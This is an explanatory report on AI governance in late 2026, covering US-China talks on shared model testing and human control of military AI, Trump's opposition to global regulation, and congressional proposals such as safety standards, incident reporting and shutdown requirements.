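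In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could eventually help with verification, because countries must agree on how to measure AI before they can agree to limit it.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency as saying that Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum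 Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it gives no details, and the other two articles don't mention this.

The military agreement could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it doesn't restrict automated AI research. Trump also doesn't seem to want a wider agreement. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that in a speech during the same trip, he rejected any global regulation that would restrain AI. Three days before the summit, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

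Congress has shown more interest in binding rules. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed permanently banning superintelligence and creating a federal department of AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

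Members of Congress still had no clear consensus on AI rules by 4 December, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). They were considering safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a requirement that some companies keep the ability to shut down their systems. They had not decided whether federal rules should override state laws. The public seems to want more caution, as 64% of Americans said in a September poll that AI was developing too fast.

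Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and may get some Republican support, but Trump could veto a bill he thought would hold the AI industry back. If a bill introduced that month took as long as New York's RAISE Act to go from proposal to first requirements, companies would not have to comply until November 2028.
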